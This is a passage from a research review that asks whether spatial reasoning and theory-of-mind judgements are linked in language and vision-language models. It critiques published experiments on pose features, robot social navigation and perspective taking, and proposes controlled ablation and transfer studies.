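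One of their errors looks like a failure of binding. In each story, one character moves an object, so that character always knows where it is. But Olmo2-13B's predictions about this character depended on whether the *other* character had seen the move. The model seems to have partly bound one character's knowledge to the other, which could happen no matter how well it represented the layout.

To separate the two readings, an experiment has to isolate the geometry from the binding. It could use four kinds of text prompt:

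| Prompt | What the text says | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated viewpoint | The desk is on the right from the door and on the left from the window | On which side is it from the window? |
| Calculated viewpoint | Where the desk, door and window are, and that the observer at the window faces south | On which side is it from the window? |
| Belief | Sally was out of the house when Anne moved the marble | Where does Sally think it is? |
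| Photograph | Anne moved the marble after someone photographed it | Where is it in the photograph? |

Both viewpoint prompts require the model to bind a side to an observer, but only the calculated one requires geometry. Researchers would look for components that the model needs for the calculated viewpoint but not for the stated one. Swapping those components between prompts with different headings should change the calculated side as the geometry predicts, which would confirm that the components do the conversion. Researchers would then disable these components and measure the model's accuracy on beliefs and photographs, with random units and arithmetic units as controls.

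If general binding is the only connection between tracking places and tracking beliefs, neither the belief answers nor the photograph answers should get worse, because the selected components exclude the binding machinery. If there is a more specific link, only the belief answers should get worse. If both get worse, the components probably do something more general than geometry, such as combining several facts.

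## Adding or removing spatial information and measuring social judgement

Researchers can also change the spatial information a model has, keep everything else the same, and measure whether its judgements about people change. For example, they could show a VLM a picture of Sally in the doorway and ask whether she saw Anne move the marble, then ask again with a line of text giving both people's positions and the direction Sally is facing. If accuracy rises, the model's errors were partly due to missing spatial information.

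Any extra text might improve the model's accuracy, so a control prompt should add a line of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the furniture. The spatial line also mustn't contain the answer, because a line like "Sally was watching the box" would improve accuracy without any spatial reasoning.

### Twelve numbers about two people

*Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (Qin and Isik, 2025) used silent three-second videos of two people doing everyday things. At least ten people had rated each video from 1 to 5 on the size of the scene, the distance between the two people, how much they faced each other, whether they were communicating, and whether they were acting together physically, as in dancing or fighting. Qin and Isik fitted their predictions on 177 videos and tested them on 47.

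They compared two descriptions of each video. One was the activations of a vision network, taken from the layer that worked best in cross-validation. They tested 351 networks, including several CLIP models, a type that many VLMs use as their vision encoder. The other description was the 3D positions of 45 joints on each person's body, 270 numbers in total, which pose-estimation software extracted from the same video. They used ridge regression to predict each rating from each description, and scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual ratings.

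The researchers then reduced the joints to 12 numbers giving each person's position (x, y, z) and facing direction (dx, dy, dz). These predicted the ratings almost as well as all 270, with an average difference in correlation of 0.03. They then added the 12 numbers to each network's activations and refitted the regressions.

| Rating | Lead of 3D joints over the average network | Networks that the joints beat | Average gain from adding the 12 numbers |
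|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.06 | 93% | 0.06 |
| Distance between the people | 0.05 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Facing each other | 0.25 | 99% | 0.29 |
| Communicating | 0.07 | 76% | 0.15 |
| Acting together physically | 0.27 | 98% | 0.08 |

The joints' lead was statistically significant only for facing. With 47 test videos, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.82, so the smaller leads could easily be due to chance. The best networks also did well on their own, with one CLIP model scoring 0.78 on facing and 0.63 on communicating.

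Depth mattered a lot. A 2D version of the 12 numbers, which kept only positions and directions in the picture, scored 0.29 lower on average than the full joints. In a related finding, *Eyes on VLM* (2026) reports that language models given the positions of people's heads in a picture, but not the picture itself, were close to chance at judging who was looking at whom. However, a head's position doesn't show which way it is turned.

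Qin and Isik also subtracted from the joints everything that a linear function could predict from the positions, the directions or both, and then predicted the ratings from what was left. For facing, the correlation was 0.75 without the positions, 0.68 without the directions and only 0.08 without either. For communicating, it was 0.28, 0.44 and 0.04 respectively. Position and direction together therefore account for nearly everything a linear predictor can get from the joints.

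Networks whose activations better predicted the 12 numbers also better predicted the social ratings, with correlations across networks from 0.32 for physical interaction to 0.66 for facing. The correlation for scene size was 0.00, so the pattern doesn't just reflect some networks being better at everything. However, the 351 networks aren't all independent cases. For instance, two pairs of ConvNeXt models have identical scores on all five ratings, which suggests that the same network appears twice under different names in each pair.

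### What the gains show about social judgement

The 12 numbers came from the same videos that the networks processed, so adding them made existing spatial information explicit. Even the pose-estimation network's best internal layer predicted the ratings worse than the average vision network did, although its output predicted them well after another program had corrected the depth. A linear regression may miss information that the later layers of a VLM could extract, so these results don't show how well a complete VLM would judge the same videos.

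Two of the four social ratings, how far apart people are and how much they face each other, are also spatial by definition, so predicting them from people's positions and directions is close to restating the input. The ratings for acting together and communicating are more informative. Adding the 12 numbers raised the correlation by 0.15 for communicating and 0.08 for acting together, compared with 0.06 for scene size.

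The small gain for acting together is odd, because the joints alone beat the average network by 0.27 on that rating and the 12 numbers captured nearly all of what the joints could predict. The combined regression probably did worse than the 12 numbers would have done alone. It had 4,732 numbers from each network and only 177 videos to learn from, so it may have relied too much on coincidences in the network's activations. The table could therefore understate the value of the spatial features. It also lacks a control regression that adds the 2D features to the networks, which would show how much of the gain comes from depth.

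The 12 numbers don't capture what people believe. Suppose Sally and Anne stand in the same places and face the same way in two videos, but Sally watched Anne move the marble in one and came in afterwards in the other. The numbers are the same for both videos, so no function of them can give Sally different beliefs. A longer record of where she was and what she could see might help, but Qin and Isik averaged positions over each three-second clip. They acknowledge that judging motivations and intentions probably requires more than these features.

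### Giving a vision-language model the spatial answers

In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a VLM, with questions closer to intentions. Their 60 scenes come from robots that people steered through crowds on a university campus. Each scene is a sequence of ten frames with numbered pedestrians, plus an overhead view of their estimated positions. Some questions are spatial, such as whether a person is in the robot's path, and others are social, such as whether the robot is avoiding, following or yielding to that person.

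People often disagree about the social questions, so a model's score is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over the questions. If three of five people answer "avoiding", a model that outputs "avoiding" scores 0.6 on that question. Even a model that always gave the most common answer would score well below 1.

Gemini 2.0 normally answered the spatial questions first and was then given its own answers as context for the social questions. The researchers then replaced those spatial answers with the ones most people had given. The table also shows scores for a simple program that used only estimated positions.

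| Social question | Gemini, own spatial answers | Gemini, people's spatial answers | Position rule | Most popular human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person affect the robot? | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| What is the robot doing about the person? | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Does the robot affect the person? | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| What is the person doing about the robot? | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
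| Should the person affect the robot next? | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| What should the robot do next? | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| What will the person do next? | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Better spatial answers improved all seven social scores, the first by 0.14. This is the most direct evidence that poor spatial information limits a VLM's social judgements. But Gemini may have improved just by applying the very simple rule in the fourth column, which is to answer "yes" or "avoid" if the person is in the robot's path to its goal. People's spatial answers included whether the person was in the path, and with them Gemini scored within 0.03 of the rule on every question.

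Munje and colleagues recognised that one spatial answer might reveal a social one. In a further experiment, they found smaller gains that still appeared on every question, but they give no figures. The position rule also averaged 0.71 on the social questions, compared with 0.66 for the best VLM. Much of what is labelled social reasoning in this benchmark can therefore be inferred from where people are walking.

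Removing the view from above had less consistent effects. GPT-4o's social score fell from 0.47 to 0.42 and its spatial score from 0.56 to 0.51, while Gemini 2.0's scores hardly changed. Gemini's spatial answers were no worse without the view, so the model probably made little use of it. Removing information can affect a model's social judgement only if the model was using that information.

### Where one person thinks another is

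In *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, Zhou and Kong (2026) tested a judgement they describe as a belief about a belief. Person A wears a camera and microphones, and person B is somewhere in the same home. The model has to work out from A's recording where B thinks A is, usually by choosing among front-left, front-right, back-left and back-right.

When Zhou and Kong asked a Gemini model directly, it got 34.4% right, not far above guessing. (Their abstract gives a baseline of 42%, which matches neither baseline in their results.) They then split the task between two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro watched the video and wrote down structured facts, including whether B was visible and which side of B's head faced A. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read these facts and decided what B believed.

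| Spatial facts given to DeepSeek | With audio | Without audio |
|---|---|---|
| Partial: B's orientation, visibility and whether B is still, with A's own position and heading | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Full: the same, with distances, directions and landmarks | 50.0% | 50.7% |

The split system scored up to 16.3 points higher than the direct question, and Zhou and Kong conclude that this kind of reasoning requires explicit geometry. The comparison can't establish that, because the split system also had a second model and detailed instructions. The table isolates the effect of the spatial facts better, and it shows that the richer description added only 0.9 to 1.5 points over the partial one. However, the partial description already included B's orientation, which matters most. A fairer test would keep both models and the instructions but remove B's orientation or replace it with one from another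 clip.

Accuracy improved most in clips where neither person could see the other, from 21.2% to 47.7%. Zhou and Kong attribute successes like these to sound, but removing the audio lowered accuracy in these clips by less than one percentage point. DeepSeek also had facts from neighbouring frames and A's own movements, which more likely explain the improvement.

When B was visible, the instructions supplied much of the solution by telling DeepSeek to use the side of B's head that faced A as B's belief. If A sees the front-left of B's head, then A is to B's front-left, so DeepSeek only had to copy a word. Gemini had identified the side facing A correctly 59.7% of the time from video alone, which suggests that reading B's orientation was a major obstacle.

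It is also doubtful that the task tests beliefs. Its clips and annotations come from SAVVY-Bench, which Chen, Cui and colleagues built from the tracked positions and headings of people in the recordings (*SAVVY*, 2025). The correct answer therefore appears to be A's actual position relative to B, even when B can't see A. That makes the task closer to Level 2 perspective taking than to a false-belief task.

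A small change would make it a test of false belief. Suppose B stands at (2, 4) in the small room and sees A at (3, 1). B turns to face north, and A then silently walks to (1, 1). A is now behind B and to the left, but B should still think A is behind and to the right. Asked where B thinks A is, a model that only converts true positions into B's frame would answer "back-left", while a model that also tracks what B saw would answer "back-right".

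### Artificial units for a partner's location

Fang and colleagues trained agents that cooperate in a maze. One part of each agent's network received the agent's own state and its partner's state, and learned to predict what would happen to both. After training, some of its units responded to the agent's own location, some to the partner's location, as social place cells do, and some to both. Others responded to the distance between the two agents, with different units for short, medium and long distances.

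The researchers disabled 20 of the distance units and compared this network with the intact one and with one that had 20 random units disabled. Over 50 test episodes per condition, disabling the distance units worsened distance predictions significantly more than disabling random units. Disabling partner-location units in an earlier part of the network also worsened position predictions.

Distance to a partner is a spatial quantity, though, so this lesion shows that spatial units support a spatial prediction. The researchers had also selected the units because they responded to distance. A stronger control would disable 20 equally active units that respond to the agent's own location. Coordination got worse when the researchers removed the whole module containing the partner units. That is closer to a social effect, but it still doesn't involve inferring false beliefs or intentions.

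The results show that training can produce partner-location units, but these networks were built specifically for navigation and are not foundation models, so the results don't show that ordinary language or image training produces such units.

### Training on space and testing on beliefs

The most direct experiment would be to train a foundation model on spatial tasks and then test it on tasks about false beliefs or intentions, or the reverse. No study published by November 2026 appears to have done this. Researchers have trained models on one kind of task or the other, but tested them on the same kind.

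Spatial training often carries over to other spatial tests, but none of the tests described here covers beliefs. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that Bagel, a model that can read and generate images, improved by 8 to 11.5 points on three spatial benchmarks outside its training tasks. *S-Mind* (2026) uses four benchmarks, including one for perspective taking. The MindCube experiments measured answers to questions about layouts.

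*Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* comes nearest, because it tests perspective-taking and separates the effect of spatial information from the form it takes. Leonard and Murray trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-13B with special tokens for body position and, as a control, a version that received the same information in ordinary words. On their main perspective-taking test, the original model scored 50%, the version with words 83%, and the versions with tokens 95–98%. On 3DSRBench, which uses photographs, the version with words scored 63% and the versions with tokens 54–57%. Much of the gain therefore came from the information itself, whether it was given as words or tokens.

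Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to write if–then rules that connect what someone perceives to what they will do. This worked better than prompting or ordinary fine-tuning on four theory-of-mind benchmarks. However, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found that small models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the benchmarks they were trained on without gaining a general ability. If theory-of-mind training doesn't transfer even to other theory-of-mind tests, a trained model's failure to improve on spatial tasks would be weak evidence about whether the two abilities are linked.

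A gain would also be ambiguous, because training on one kind of reasoning can help with unrelated kinds. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), reinforcement learning on games raised scores on algebra by 21.8%. A transfer study would therefore need several copies of the same starting model, each with different training:

| Training | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Layout questions about described rooms | – |
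| Questions about colours and materials in the same rooms | Practice at following descriptions |
| Arithmetic, with the same amount of training | General gains in reasoning |
| No further training | Changes in the test conditions |

The result to report is the difference between gains:

```
specific gain = gain on beliefs after layout training
              − gain on beliefs after control training
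```

Suppose accuracy on false-belief stories rises from 60% to 70% after training on layouts and from 60% to 67% after training on colours, so the gain specific to layouts is 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need nearly 3,800 stories for each model if the models' errors were independent, and fewer if both models tended to fail on the same stories. They should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on identical data can differ by a few points.

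The choice of belief test matters as much as the training. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that belief questions are especially prone to shortcuts when a model can answer them just by tracking how things change. Questions about intentions are less prone to them. Layout training might therefore improve tracking without improving theory of mind. The outdated-photograph control would help detect this, because equal gains on photographs and beliefs would suggest an improvement that isn't specific to theory of mind.

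If spatial training lowers a model's belief scores, the cause may be general forgetting rather than a conflict between spatial ability and theory of mind. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a whole model on viewpoint rotation improved its spatial scores but caused it to lose general abilities. Fine-tuning only the attention heads that mattered most for the task avoided most of this loss. A transfer study could use the same selective fine-tuning and test grammar and general knowledge before and after training to check for forgetting.

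The reverse study would train one copy of the model on belief stories and another on photograph stories, then ask both to write maps of new rooms. The belief stories should contain no directions or lines of sight, so that the model doesn't practise spatial reasoning during its social training.
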